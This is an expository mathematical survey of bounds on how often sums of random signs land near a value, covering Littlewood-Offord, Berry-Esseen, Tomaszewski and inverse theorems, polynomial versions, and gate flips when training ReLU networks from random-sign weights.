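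A simpler consequence is that if every α_i is at least 1/2, then Q(S, 2) is at most √(2/(πλ)), where λ is the sum of the 1 − α_i. For random signs this bound is √2 times Erdős's, but it also applies to weights that are usually zero. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs equal to 1, and each weight is independently 0 with probability 0.9 and +1 or −1 with probability 0.05 each. An interval of length 1 contains any one weight with probability at most 0.9, so λ = 100, and the weighted sum falls in such an interval with probability at most 0.08. Erdős's bound for 100 random signs is about the same.

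### The normal curve and the Berry-Esseen theorem

The Berry-Esseen theorem compares a sum directly with a normal variable. Let X_1, ..., X_n be independent with mean zero and variances adding up to 1, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. Then, for every x,

|P(X_1 + ... + X_n ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ C · (sum of the averages of |X_i|³).

Keller and Klein give 0.56 as the best known Berry-Esseen constant for summands of different sizes. For summands with the same distribution, He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, give 0.4690, which works for every n. Esseen showed that no constant below 0.4097 can work. He and Cheng proved that this lower bound suffices once n exceeds about e^(10^17), but whether it suffices for every n is still open.

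For a Rademacher sum with ‖a‖ = 1, the average of |a_i e_i|³ is simply |a_i|³. Since S is symmetric, P(|S| ≤ t) = 2P(S ≤ t) − 1. Applying the theorem at x = t, and using the fact that the normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π), we get

P(|S| ≤ t) ≤ 0.80 t + 1.12 · (|a_1|³ + ... + |a_n|³).

The first term is the normal probability of a short interval around zero, with its exact coefficient √(2/π). The second term does not depend on t. It is at most 1.12 M, because each |a_i|³ is at most M a_i², and at least 1.12/√n, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. This method therefore cannot prove that an atom is smaller than order 1/√n, even when the arithmetic of the coefficients makes it smaller. With equal coefficients, the second term is 1.12/√n (0.94/√n with the constant for identical summands), and the true atom is about 0.80/√n.

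The same argument for an interval anywhere on the line gives a bound of 0.40r plus the same floor, and this sum is at most 1.52 · max(r, M). Berry-Esseen thus implies the ratio bound with almost the same constant, and it is nearly four times sharper for intervals much longer than M. The advantage of the ratio bound is that its proof fits on half a page. For the 10,000 coefficients 1, 1/√2, ..., 1/100, the coefficient vector has length 3.13. Berry-Esseen bounds the probability of an interval of length 1 by 0.22, while Erdős's theorem gives 0.37 and the ratio bound gives 0.48.

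The table shows how the methods bound P(|S| ≤ 0.1) for the two test vectors, using 0.56 throughout.

| Method | Flat vector | Lopsided vector |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.080 | 0.069 |
| Ratio bound, all coefficients | 0.30 | above 1 |
| Ratio bound, largest coefficient discarded | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Berry-Esseen, all coefficients | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Berry-Esseen, largest coefficient discarded | 0.19 | 0.24 |

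Erdős's bound is better than any of these for both vectors (0.080 and 0.158), because nearly all their coefficients are equal.

Berry-Esseen works for the coefficients 1/√i because no single one accounts for much of the vector's length. It fails on the lopsided vector, where the cube of 0.8 alone contributes 0.57 to the floor, because the sum's distribution has two humps and a normal curve fits it poorly. Fixing the sign of the large coefficient gives a better bound than discarding that coefficient. If e_1 = +1, the remaining sum has to lie between −0.9 and −0.7, which a normal variable with standard deviation 0.6 does with probability 0.055. Adding the floor of 0.112 for the 100 small coefficients gives 0.167, and by symmetry the same bound holds if e_1 = −1. Fixing signs doesn't help with the halving sequence, because every tail is as lopsided as the whole. The Berry-Esseen floor for that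 sequence is 0.83 at every interval length, whereas Esseen's inequality gave 0.046 at length 0.01.

Averages such as the mean of |S| are much closer to their normal values than the probabilities of short intervals are. *A Sharp Small-Coefficient Variant of Khintchine's Inequality and the Sharp π/2 Theorem* (2026) proves that the mean of |S| differs from the normal value √(2/π) = 0.798 by at most a constant times M², while the Berry-Esseen error can be of order M. The mean is 0.796 for the flat vector and about 0.85 for the lopsided one. The average output of a ReLU neuron with no bias is half the mean of |S|, so on a flat input it is almost the same for sign weights as for Gaussian weights, even though 8 per cent of the sign-weight neurons have a weighted sum of exactly zero.

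Zhilova (2026), in *Sharp and explicit Berry–Esseen inequalities over convex sets*, proves a similar theorem for several neurons that receive the same random sign inputs. Suppose d neurons have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and let v_i list their d weights for input i. For any convex set, the probability that the vector of weighted sums lands in it differs from the probability for d independent standard normal variables by at most 10.9 times the square root of the sum of ‖v_i‖⁴. The region where all d sums lie within t of zero is a cube, so the probability of landing there is at most (0.80t)^d plus this error bound. If all weights have size 1/√n, the error bound is 10.9d/√n, which for two neurons falls below 0.1 only with about 47,500 inputs. For small t, the main term (0.80t)^d shrinks with every neuron added, whereas Kleitman's bound does not, because it allows all the weight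 vectors to be parallel.

### How often the sum is large

All the bounds so far limit how often S is small, and they weaken or fail when a few coefficients dominate. For every coefficient vector, however, |S| exceeds half the standard deviation of S with at least a fixed positive probability. This follows from the averages of S² and S⁴ by the Paley-Zygmund method.

Scale the coefficients so that ‖a‖ = 1, which makes the average of S² equal to 1. To find the average of S⁴, multiply out the fourth power. A product of signs averages to zero unless every sign occurs an even number of times, so the surviving terms are a_i⁴ and, for each pair of different indices, 6a_i²a_j². Their total is

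average of S⁴ = 3 − 2(a_1⁴ + ... + a_n⁴) ≤ 3.

Now split the average of S² according to whether |S| exceeds a number x between 0 and 1. The part with |S| ≤ x contributes at most x². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the part with |S| > x contributes at most the square root of (average of S⁴) · P(|S| > x). Hence 1 ≤ x² + √(3P(|S| > x)), and rearranging gives

P(|S| > x) ≥ (1 − x²)²/3.

At x = 1/2 the right-hand side is 3/16, or 0.1875. The true probability is 0.617 for the flat vector and 0.709 for the lopsided one. Using the exact fourth moment instead of 3 raises the bound for the lopsided vector to 0.258, so a dominant coefficient helps here. *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses a related moment bound, that the mean of |S| is at least 1/√3 of its standard deviation when the coefficients are equal.

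The best possible constants are also known. *Rademacher Concentration Inequalities* lists them and describes a computer-assisted proof from 2023. The best constant at x is the minimum of P(|S| ≥ x) over all coefficient vectors of length 1, and it is a step function of x. It is 3/8 at x = 1/2, attained by five equal coefficients, and 7/32 at x = 1, attained by six. For x > 1 it is 0, because |S| is always 1 when there is only one coefficient. The Paley-Zygmund bound is half the best constant at x = 1/2 and 0 at x = 1.

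These guarantees still hold when we add a bias b, which we can again treat as one more coefficient with its own random sign. The enlarged sum has standard deviation √(1 + b²), and its absolute value has the same distribution as |S + b| because S is symmetric. The guarantee for all Rademacher sums therefore gives P(|S + b| ≥ x√(1 + b²)) ≥ p, which implies P(|S + b| ≥ x) ≥ p.

So if a layer's weights are random signs times s, then for any input x and any bias, on average at least 3/8 of the neurons have a pre-activation of absolute value at least s‖x‖/2. Changing such a neuron's weight vector by less than s/2 in length cannot flip its gate. If instead the weights are fixed and the inputs are vectors of random signs, any neuron's pre-activation has absolute value at least half the length of its weight vector on at least 3/8 of the possible inputs.

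### Tomaszewski's problem

The opposite question is how often S stays within one standard deviation of zero. Chebyshev's inequality, the standard bound from the variance, gives nothing at exactly one standard deviation. In 1986 Richard Guy published a question that he attributed to Bogusław Tomaszewski, and the conjecture that grew out of it is that at least half of the sign patterns satisfy |S| ≤ ‖a‖. Holzman and Kleitman proved that |S| < ‖a‖ for at least 3/8 of the patterns, a fraction that four equal coefficients attain, and later authors raised the bound for |S| ≤ ‖a‖ to 0.46. Keller and Klein proved the full conjecture in 2020:

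P(|S| ≤ ‖a‖) ≥ 1/2.

Any vector with exactly two nonzero coefficients attains the bound. When the vector is scaled to length 1, |S| is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values if the two terms have the same sign, which exceeds 1, and the difference between them if the signs differ, which is below 1. The probabilities for the flat and lopsided vectors are 0.729 and 0.617.

The proof, still with ‖a‖ = 1, splits into cases by the size M of the largest coefficient. When M is small, the normal approximation should suffice, because a normal variable stays within one standard deviation with probability 0.682. With the general Berry-Esseen constant, however, the guaranteed probability is 0.682 − 1.12M, which stays above 1/2 only for M up to 0.162. Keller and Klein used the product of cosines to sharpen the comparison for random signs, which extended the argument to M = 0.31. It cannot go much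 further, since nine coefficients of 1/3 give |S| < 1 with probability 63/128, just under half.

Large coefficients need other arguments. If the two largest add up to at least 1, Keller and Klein follow the running total of the remaining terms until it crosses a chosen level, and then apply the theorem to a shorter sum. For most of the vectors in between, they map sign patterns whose sums land in an outer interval to distinct patterns whose sums land in an inner one, which shows that the inner interval is at least as likely. They also used a small computer check for two cases.

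By symmetry, the theorem implies that S exceeds ‖a‖ for at most a quarter of the sign patterns. It also shows that many gates are easy to flip. If a neuron has no bias and its weights have size s and random signs, its pre-activation on x has size at most s‖x‖ with probability at least 1/2. Moving the weight vector along x by more than s, in the direction that shrinks the pre-activation, then flips the gate. With 10,000 inputs the weight vector has length 100s, so on average at least half of the gates can be flipped by a change of just over 1 per cent of that length.

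## How the arithmetic of the coefficients changes the bound

Erdős's theorem, the ratio bound and the Berry-Esseen bound use only the sizes of the coefficients. None of them can be smaller than order 1/√n, because the sum has an atom that large when the coefficients are equal. Other coefficients can give far smaller atoms. The largest atom is 0.375 for four equal coefficients but only 0.0625 for four in a halving sequence. For the coefficients 1, 2, 3 and 4 it is 0.125, because no total comes from more than two of the 16 sign patterns.

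Two sign patterns have the same total exactly when the signed coefficients on which they differ sum to zero. If they differ only in the first three signs, then a_1e_1 + a_2e_2 + a_3e_3 equals its own negative, so it is zero. Every coincidence between different patterns therefore comes from a relation ±a_i ± a_j ± ... = 0 among some of the coefficients. If all the coefficients are equal, every pair satisfies such a relation. The number of coincidences also controls the largest atom p, because if S′ is an independent copy of S, then P(S = S′) is the sum of the squares of the atoms, which lies between p² and p.

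### Distinct coefficients

The simplest relation between coefficients is a_i = a_j. If all the coefficients are different, the bound improves from order 1/√n to order 1/n^(3/2). According to Nguyen and Vu's 2013 survey, Erdős and Moser proved this bound with an extra factor of log n and conjectured that the factor was unnecessary, which Sárközy and Szemerédi later proved. The exponent is easy to guess when the coefficients are whole numbers. Among n different whole numbers, many must have size at least of order n, so the sum has a standard deviation of at least order n^(3/2) and can spread its probability over about that many values.

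Richard Stanley proved that, among all sets of n distinct positive coefficients, 1, 2, ..., n gives S the largest atom. If zero and negative coefficients are also allowed and n is odd, the integers from −(n−1)/2 to (n−1)/2 give the largest atom. It is about 2.76/n^(3/2), and *Optimal Inverse Littlewood-Offord theorems* (Nguyen and Vu, 2010) gives the constant. For 1, 2, ..., n the constant is half as large. Changing the sign of a coefficient doesn't change the distribution of S, so the symmetric set is equivalent to using each nonzero size twice, which concentrates S on fewer values.

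The table compares four sets of 100 coefficients. In the first three, the totals lie on a grid of spacing 2, so the probability of the most likely total is close to twice the peak density of a normal variable with the same standard deviation.

| 100 coefficients | Standard deviation | Largest atom |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, ..., 1 | 10 | 0.080 |
| 1, 2, 3, ..., 100 | 582 | 0.0014 |
| 1, 4, 9, ..., 10,000 | 45,280 | 0.000018 |
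| 1, 2, 4, ..., 2^99 | 7 × 10^29 | 8 × 10^−31 |

Krishnapur presents Robert Proctor's simplification of Stanley's proof, which applies Erdős's antichain idea to a different order on the sign patterns. With the positive coefficients sorted by size, two moves generate this order. One shifts a plus sign to the next larger coefficient, if that one has a minus sign, and the other turns a minus sign on the smallest coefficient into a plus. Each move raises the total because the coefficients are positive and distinct, so patterns with equal totals form an antichain. For the coefficients 1, 2, ..., n, each move raises the sum of the coefficients with plus signs by exactly 1, so the patterns fall into levels according to that sum. Proctor used linear algebra to show that no antichain is larger than the middle level, and the coefficients 1, 2, ..., n give all the patterns in that level the same total.

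Requiring the coefficients to be distinct limits the size of the atoms but not the probability of short intervals. The coefficients 1.000001, 1.000002, ..., 1.000100 are all different, and the largest atom of their signed sum is only about 0.0002. But every total is within 0.006 of the total that 100 ones would give with the same signs, so the interval from −0.006 to 0.006 still has probability 0.080. A bound of order 1/n^(3/2) for an interval of length 1 requires a fixed share of the coefficients to be at least 1 apart from one another.

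### Halász's theorem

Ruling out further relations lowers the bound further. For nonzero whole-number coefficients, let R_k be the number of ways to choose 2k of them in order, with repetition allowed, and a sign for each, so that the signed sum is zero. Gábor Halász proved in 1977 that

largest atom of S ≤ C_k · R_k / n^(2k + 1/2),

where C_k depends only on k. There are (2n)^(2k) choices in all, so R_k/n^(2k) measures how common the relations of length 2k are.

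For arbitrary coefficients, R_k is at most (2n)^(2k), which gives the usual order 1/√n. For distinct positive coefficients, R_1 is 2n, because a_i − a_j = 0 only when i = j, and the bound has order 1/n^(3/2). If different pairs of coefficients also have different sums, R_2 has order n² and the bound has order 1/n^(5/2). If the same holds for triples, the bound has order 1/n^(7/2), and so on.

The proof uses Fourier analysis. Let T be the sum of the coefficients with plus signs. Since S is 2T minus a constant, S and T have the same atoms. The average of e^(2πiθm) over θ from 0 to 1 is 1 if m = 0 and 0 for any other whole number m. Applying this to m = T − t and averaging over the signs gives

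P(T = t) ≤ ∫ |cos(πa_1θ) · ... · cos(πa_nθ)| dθ, with θ from 0 to 1.

Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest whole number, and let F(θ) = d(a_1θ)² + ... + d(a_nθ)². Since |cos(πx)| ≤ exp(−4.9 d(x)²), the integrand is at most exp(−4.9 F(θ)). The atom can be large only if F is small for many θ.

Two estimates limit the length of the set where F is small. First, if F(θ_i) ≤ t for i = 1, ..., m, then F(θ_1 + ... + θ_m) ≤ m²t, by the triangle and Cauchy-Schwarz inequalities. Second, the sum of m copies of a set on the circle is at least m times as long as the set, unless the sum fills the circle. Together they show that the length of the set where F ≤ t is at most of order √(t/n) times the length of the set where F ≤ n/(4π²). Integrating over t then bounds the atom by C/√n times the length of the set where F ≤ n/(4π²), plus an exponentially small term, where C is a constant.

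The second estimate bounds the length of that larger set. Since cos(2πx) ≥ 1 − 2π²d(x)², the sum cos(2πa_1θ) + ... + cos(2πa_nθ) is at least n/2 wherever F ≤ n/(4π²). When we expand the 2k-th power of this sum and average over θ, only the terms from relations of length 2k remain, so the average is R_k/4^k. By Markov's inequality, the set has length at most (R_k/4^k)/(n/2)^(2k) = R_k/n^(2k), which completes the proof.

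Halász also treated vectors in d dimensions. He assumed that in every direction a fixed share of the vectors have a component of at least 1, and that among the signed sums of d of the vectors, at least a fixed share of n^d lie at least 1 apart. The random sum then falls in any given ball of radius 1 with probability at most of order n^(−3d/2). Kleitman's theorem does not need these assumptions, but it gives only a bound of order 1/√n in every dimension.

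For vectors of length 1, the probability that the sum lands in a fixed region near the origin also has a lower bound. József Beck showed that it never falls below order n^(−d/2), the rate for a d-dimensional normal variable. *Parity in vector balancing and reverse Littlewood–Offord problems* (2025) studies how small this probability can be. In the plane with an odd number of vectors, mathematicians have only upper and lower bounds on the exact minimum.

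### What a large atom reveals about the coefficients

The inverse Littlewood-Offord problem starts from a large atom and asks what the coefficients must look like. Its central concept is the generalised arithmetic progression, or GAP. A symmetric GAP of rank r consists of all numbers

x_1g_1 + ... + x_rg_r,

where the steps g_j are fixed and each x_j runs over the whole numbers from −M_j to M_j. It is proper if different choices of the x_j always give different numbers. For example, the steps 1 and 1,000 with M_1 = M_2 = 2 give a proper GAP of rank 2 with 25 elements, in five clusters of five.

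Coefficients from a small GAP always produce a large atom. Suppose all n coefficients lie in a proper symmetric GAP of rank r with N elements. Then S also has the form x_1g_1 + ... + x_rg_r, where each x_j is a Rademacher sum with standard deviation at most M_j√n. With high probability S therefore takes one of at most a constant times n^(r/2)·N values, so one of them has probability at least of order 1/(n^(r/2)·N).

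Terence Tao and Van Vu proved that this is essentially the only way to get an atom at least as large as a fixed power of 1/n. In *A sharp inverse Littlewood-Offord theorem* (2009), they showed that if S has an atom of at least n^(−C), then all but about n^(1−ε) of the coefficients lie in a proper symmetric GAP. Its rank r is at most a constant depending on C and ε, and its size is at most of order n^(C − r/2 + ε). Nguyen and Vu's 2010 paper removed the factor n^ε. If p is the largest atom, all but εn of the coefficients lie in a GAP with at most a constant times 1/(p·n^(r/2)) elements, a bound that matches the construction above.

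Some exceptions to the GAP structure are unavoidable. Adding an arbitrary coefficient at most halves the largest atom, because the new sign is + with probability 1/2. Ten arbitrary coefficients therefore reduce the largest atom by at most a factor of 1,024, even if they are unrelated to the GAP that contains the rest.

The Sárközy-Szemerédi theorem follows from the Nguyen-Vu theorem. Suppose that n distinct coefficients have an atom of at least c/n^(3/2). Then 90 per cent of them lie in a GAP of rank r ≥ 1 with at most a constant times n^((3−r)/2)/c elements, which is at most a constant times n/c because r ≥ 1. If c is large enough, the GAP has fewer than 0.9n elements, so it cannot contain 0.9n distinct coefficients.

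Tao and Vu developed the theory to study random matrices, including the probability that a matrix of random signs is singular. *Arak Inequalities for Concentration Functions and the Littlewood–Offord Problem* (2015) derives inverse principles from Arak's work, which predates the theory, and some of these principles overlap with its theorems. *Geometric and o-minimal Littlewood-Offord problems* (2021) extends the inverse theorem for vector sums from single points to geometric sets, including curved surfaces such as spheres.

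Inverse theorems also show that large atoms are rare. Every vector of n integers between −N and N, where N is at most a power of n, has an atom of at least order 1/(N√n), because its sum usually stays in a range of length proportional to N√n. For any fixed ε > 0, a vector with an atom above n^ε/(N√n) must have nearly all its entries in a small GAP, and counting shows that only a vanishing fraction of the (2N + 1)^n vectors do. *Almost all graphs are determined by their generalized spectrum* (2026) proves similar estimates for arithmetic modulo a prime and uses them to treat structured eigenvectors separately from typical ones. The Nguyen-Vu theorem also supplies a key lemma in *An asymptotically optimal bound for the concentration function* (2026), which concerns sums of general independent integer variables.

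### The least common denominator

Mark Rudelson and Roman Vershynin measure the arithmetic structure of the coefficients by a single number, the least common denominator (LCD), which leads to a bound for intervals as well as single points. For a coefficient vector a scaled to length 1, and constants γ between 0 and 1 and α > 0, the LCD is the smallest θ > 0 at which θa comes within min(γθ, α) of a vector of whole numbers. The coefficients are then close to whole-number multiples of 1/θ, so θ acts as an approximate common denominator. The term γθ excludes very small θ, for which θa is close to the zero vector only because it is short.

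Let D be the LCD. Combining Esseen's inequality with the bound on the cosine from Halász's proof gives |φ(πθ)| ≤ exp(−4.9γ²θ²) + exp(−4.9α²) for θ below D. Integrating gives

Q(S, r) ≤ 2.6 r/γ + 2.1 exp(−4.9α²) for every r ≥ 1/(πD).

Unlike the ratio bound, this bound keeps improving as r falls below the largest coefficient, until r reaches about 1/(πD) or the exponential term dominates.

With n = 100, γ = 1/2 and α = 2, the exponential term is less than 10^−8. For the flat vector with all coefficients 0.1, the nearest whole-number vector to θa is zero until θ = 5. After that it is (1, ..., 1), at distance 10 − θ, which falls to α = 2 at θ = 8, so the LCD is 8. The coefficients 1, 2, ..., 100, scaled to length 1, become whole numbers again when multiplied by about 582, and their LCD is about 580.

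For a vector with a randomly chosen direction, we can estimate the LCD by comparing volumes. Once θ is large, the fractional parts of the 100 entries of θa behave like the coordinates of a uniformly random point in a 100-dimensional cube of side 1. A ball of radius 2 has only about 3 × 10^−10 of the cube's volume, so we expect θ to reach order 10^9 before θa comes within 2 of a whole-number vector. If α is a small multiple of √n, the same estimate makes the LCD grow exponentially with n.

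| Vector of length 1, n = 100 | LCD | Shortest interval covered | Bound at that length | Largest atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.080 |
| Proportional to 1, 2, ..., 100 | 580 | 0.00055 | 0.003 | 0.0014 |
| Random direction | about 10^9 | about 3 × 10^−10 | about 10^−8 | 8 × 10^−31 |

### Equal weights and generic weights in a neuron

Suppose a neuron's n weights are drawn from a continuous distribution and then held fixed, while its inputs are random signs. Two different inputs can give the same pre-activation only if a signed sum of some of the weights is zero. There are finitely many such sums, and each is zero with probability zero, so almost surely all 2^n pre-activations differ and each occurs with probability 2^(−n).

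Generic weights remove the floor under Q, but not the part proportional to r. By Chebyshev's inequality, S is within 2‖w‖ of zero with probability at least 3/4, where w is the weight vector. For r up to ‖w‖, some interval of length r must therefore have probability at least 0.15 r/‖w‖, whatever the arithmetic of the weights. For 100 generic weights with ‖w‖ = 1 and no bias, a neuron's pre-activation is within 0.001 of zero on about 0.08 per cent of inputs. With equal weights, it is that close to zero on about 8 per cent of inputs.

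A bias can reverse the comparison between equal and generic weights. With 100 weights of 0.1, the weighted sums are multiples of 0.2, so a bias of 0.1 keeps every pre-activation at least 0.1 from zero. A neuron with generic weights has no such gap around its threshold. Q is the probability that the sum lands in the interval at its worst position, and with equal weights this probability depends heavily on the position.

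Low-precision weights lie between the two cases. A crude model of eight-bit storage is 1,000 weights drawn uniformly from the whole numbers between −127 and 127. The most likely value of their randomly signed sum then typically has probability about 0.0003, compared with 0.025 for 1,000 equal weights. When the weights are instead the random signs and the inputs are the coefficients, a neuron rarely has exact ties on generic real inputs but often has them on black-and-white images, whose pixels take only two values.

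### Polynomials of random signs

Baldi and Vershynin study neurons that use a polynomial of the inputs instead of a weighted sum, as a model of interactions between neighbouring synapses. Polynomials of random signs also arise in a network with two layers of sign weights. If the network has no activation functions, its output on a fixed input is a sum of products of two signs.

A polynomial in random signs of degree 2 or more can have many nonzero coefficients and still take one value with high probability. For example, (1 + e_1)(e_1 + ... + e_n) involves every sign, but it is zero whenever e_1 = −1, which happens half the time. A common way to exclude such examples is to require r terms of the top degree d, no two of which share a variable.

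For degree 2, Rosiński and Samorodnitsky, and later Costello, Tao and Vu, obtained an atom bound of order n^(−1/8) when a fixed share of the coefficients is nonzero. Their method, decoupling, splits the signs into two halves Y and Z and draws independent copies Y′ and Z′. If a quadratic polynomial F takes the value x at (Y, Z), (Y′, Z), (Y, Z′) and (Y′, Z′), then

F(Y, Z) − F(Y′, Z) − F(Y, Z′) + F(Y′, Z′) = 0.

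All terms that involve only one half cancel. The remaining expression is linear in the first half once we fix the second, so Erdős's theorem gives a bound of order n^(−1/2) on the probability of this combined event. The probability that F = x is at most the fourth root of that probability, which gives a bound of order n^(−1/8). Costello and Vu improved the exponent from 1/8 to 1/4, and Costello then brought it arbitrarily close to 1/2.

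Meka, Nguyen and Vu (2015), in *Anti-concentration for polynomials of independent random variables*, came close to the best rate for every fixed degree d. If the polynomial has r disjoint terms with coefficients of size at least 1, they bound the probability that it falls in any given interval of length 1 by exp(B·d²·(log log r)²)/√r, for an absolute constant B. They fix the few signs with the most influence until the remaining polynomial either resembles a polynomial of normal variables or is dominated by its constant term. Kwan and Sauermann (2023), in *Resolution of the quadratic Littlewood–Offord problem*, write that cutting a polynomial into pieces that suit a normal approximation seems inevitably to add logarithmic factors to the bound.

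Kwan and Sauermann proved a bound for degree 2 that is optimal up to a constant factor. If fixing fewer than m signs never determines the value of a quadratic polynomial, then the polynomial takes any given value with probability at most C/√m. Their proof still uses decoupling, but each step lowers the dimension of the quadratic part relative to the whole problem. The older method reduced the problem to a linear one in a single step and had to take a root, which weakened the bound.

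Grebennikov's 2026 paper, whose proof is by GPT-6 Pro, gives the explicit bound C·2^d·√d/√r for every degree d. The proof uses the function f = 1/(1 + |F|²), which is close to 1 where F is close to zero and is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most 2d. The total influence of f, which is the sum over all inputs of the average squared change in f when that input's sign flips, is at most of order d√n.

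We can fix all signs outside the r disjoint terms, so that n = rd, and scale F so that those terms have coefficients of size at least 1. Within each group of d signs, |F| reaches at least 1 for some setting. Wherever F is close to zero, f must therefore change within every group, so each group contributes at least order (d/2^d)·P(|F| ≤ 1/2) to the total influence. Comparing the sum of these r contributions with the upper limit on the total influence gives the bound.

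The exponential dependence on d is unavoidable. An example is the sum of 2^d products of the form (1 + e_1)(1 + e_2)···(1 + e_d), each with its own d signs. A product is nonzero only when all its signs are +1, which has probability 1/2^d, so the sum is zero with probability about 1/e ≈ 0.37 even though r = 2^d. No useful bound can therefore hold in general once the degree reaches log₂ r.

These bounds also limit how well polynomials can match the full parity, the product of all n inputs. The constant polynomials 1 and −1 each agree with parity on exactly half of the inputs. Razborov and Viola showed that, for large n, no real polynomial of degree up to ½ log₂ log₂ n agrees with parity on more than half. Meka and colleagues extended the range to log n/(15 log log n), but this is below 1 for a million inputs, so the improvement appears only at far larger n. Grebennikov extended the range to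 c·log₂ n for any fixed c < 1/2.

Wherever a polynomial F agrees with parity, it equals 1 or −1. If F has many disjoint top-degree terms, it is unlikely to take either value. Otherwise, fixing the signs of the variables in a largest collection of disjoint top-degree terms lowers the degree, because every other top-degree term shares a variable with the collection. Parity then becomes the parity of the remaining inputs, up to sign, so the same argument applies again.

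OpenAI has since proved the Gotsman-Linial conjecture, that the total influence of a threshold function of a degree-d polynomial is at most of order d√n. Grebennikov notes that this gives a second proof of the new atom bounds. If a neuron applies a threshold to such a polynomial, then on average at most order d√n of its n inputs would each change the output if flipped alone.

The rate 1/√r is only the worst case, just as equal coefficients give the worst case for linear sums. A polynomial of degree d with bounded whole-number coefficients, a fixed share of them nonzero, has a standard deviation of order n^(d/2), so one might expect its largest probability of taking any single value to be of order n^(−d/2). Costello conjectured that this holds, up to a factor n^ε, unless the polynomial is close to one that factorises. Jin, Kwan and colleagues disprove this for degree 3 and above in *Algebraic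 aspects of the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem* (2025). Their counterexample is L_1···L_d − L_(d+1)···L_(2d), where each L_j is a sum of a separate block of signs. It is zero whenever L_1 and L_(d+1) are both zero, which has probability of order 1/n.

They also prove that the atoms come close to order 1/n for quadratic polynomials whose quadratic part is not close to one of low rank. For general degrees, it is still open whether the bound improves on 1/√n by a power of n for every polynomial that is far from factorising, and Grebennikov writes that it is unclear whether the new method can help.

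## Gate flips and blocked gradients under random-sign weights

A common way to prove that gradient descent can train a network to zero loss is to show that the weights barely move. If few gates flip during training, the network stays close to a linear function of its weights, and training becomes a least-squares problem. These proofs fix the training inputs and take probabilities over the starting weights, so they must bound the probability that a random weighted sum is near zero. Almost all of them use Gaussian starting weights. Random-sign weights need a different bound, because a sum of random signs can be exactly zero with positive probability.

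### Why gates rarely flip in a wide network

Du and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent fits any training set with no two parallel inputs, if their network of m ReLU neurons without biases is wide enough. The network multiplies the output of neuron k by u_k/√m, where u_k is a random sign that stays fixed during training. With N training inputs and infinitesimally small steps, the prediction f(x_i) changes at the rate

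H_i1 (y_1 − f(x_1)) + ... + H_iN (y_N − f(x_N)),

where H_ij is the inner product of x_i and x_j times the share of neurons whose gates are on for both inputs. The errors shrink at least as fast as the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix H dictates, so the proof has to keep that eigenvalue away from zero. Let λ_0 be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of H over the random starting weights. It is positive when no two inputs are parallel.

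The proof links three estimates:

- **Loss.** While the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least λ_0/2, the length of the error vector falls at least as fast as exp(−λ_0 t/2).
- **Movement.** Over the whole of training, each neuron's weight vector then moves by at most 2√N·E/(λ_0√m), where E is the length of the initial error vector. Wider networks need less movement because many neurons share the work.
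- **Gates.** As before, a movement of at most R can flip a gate only if the starting pre-activation has size at most R, which has probability at most 0.80R for standard normal weights and inputs of length 1. An entry of H depends on two gates, so on average it changes by at most 1.6R. Adding up all N² entries and applying Markov's inequality shows that the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ_0/2 with probability 1 − δ, provided R is at most a small constant times δλ_0/N².

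The three estimates support one another if the movement is smaller than the permitted R. No neuron can then be the first to move a distance R, because until then the state of the gates ensures that the loss falls quickly, which keeps the movement below R. A width of order N⁶/(λ_0⁴δ³) is enough. Du and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions with random labels. In wider networks, a smaller share of gates flipped and the maximum distance moved by any weight vector was smaller.

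If the starting weights have standard deviation κ instead of 1, the flip probability becomes 0.80R/κ, so R must be multiplied by κ to keep that probability the same. Because the movement shrinks like 1/√m, the required width grows by a factor of 1/κ², as Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*.

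In *Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) start every neuron with the same threshold B ≥ 0, so a gate is on only when the weighted sum reaches B. A flip requires the sum to land near B, where the normal density is smaller than near 0. If the weights move by at most R_w and the bias by at most R_b, both small, the flip probability is at most a constant times (R_w + R_b)·exp(−B²/2). Most neurons stay off for any input, which reduces the computation per training step, and a width of order N⁴exp(B²)/λ_0⁴ suffices, up to logarithmic factors.

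### Flips in deep networks

Proofs for deep networks usually limit how far a whole layer's weight matrix moves, which constrains each neuron less, so counting flips takes one more step. For example, in a network with one hidden layer, suppose the squared movements of all m weight vectors add up to at most R², and choose a threshold t. At most about 0.80tm neurons have initial pre-activations within t of zero. Any other neuron can flip only if its pre-activation moves by more than t, and at most R²/t² neurons can do that. The two counts are of the same order when t = (R²/m)^(1/3), so the number of flips is at most of order (Rm)^(2/3).

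Only neurons that flip contribute to the output's departure from its linear approximation, each by at most the movement of its pre-activation divided by √m. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the total departure is at most R/√m times the square root of the number of flips, or R^(4/3)/m^(1/6). *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for L layers with the same powers of R and m, plus an extra factor of L^(8/3) and logarithms. The paper uses this bound to show that gradient descent stays near its initialization and generalizes at a nearly optimal rate if the width is a large enough polynomial in the depth.

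Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, prove optimal rates for regression with networks whose width is polynomial in the depth, the number of examples and the input dimension. Their bound on the squared departure from linearity shrinks like 1/m^(1/3), again the square of 1/m^(1/6). Both proofs use Gaussian weights inside the network and random signs only for the output weights, where the signs cause no difficulty because no gate depends on an output weight.

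Other proofs avoid probabilities by choosing starting weights whose gates are easy to follow. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) studies a ReLU network whose input is a single number, +1 or −1. From a certain asymmetric start, no gate flips until one of the network's two predictions becomes large. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) assumes every gate starts on. In high dimensions, the first step leaves the gates on for examples with positive labels and turns them off for the others. A random start violates that argument's conditions at the first step.

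### Sign weights on flat inputs

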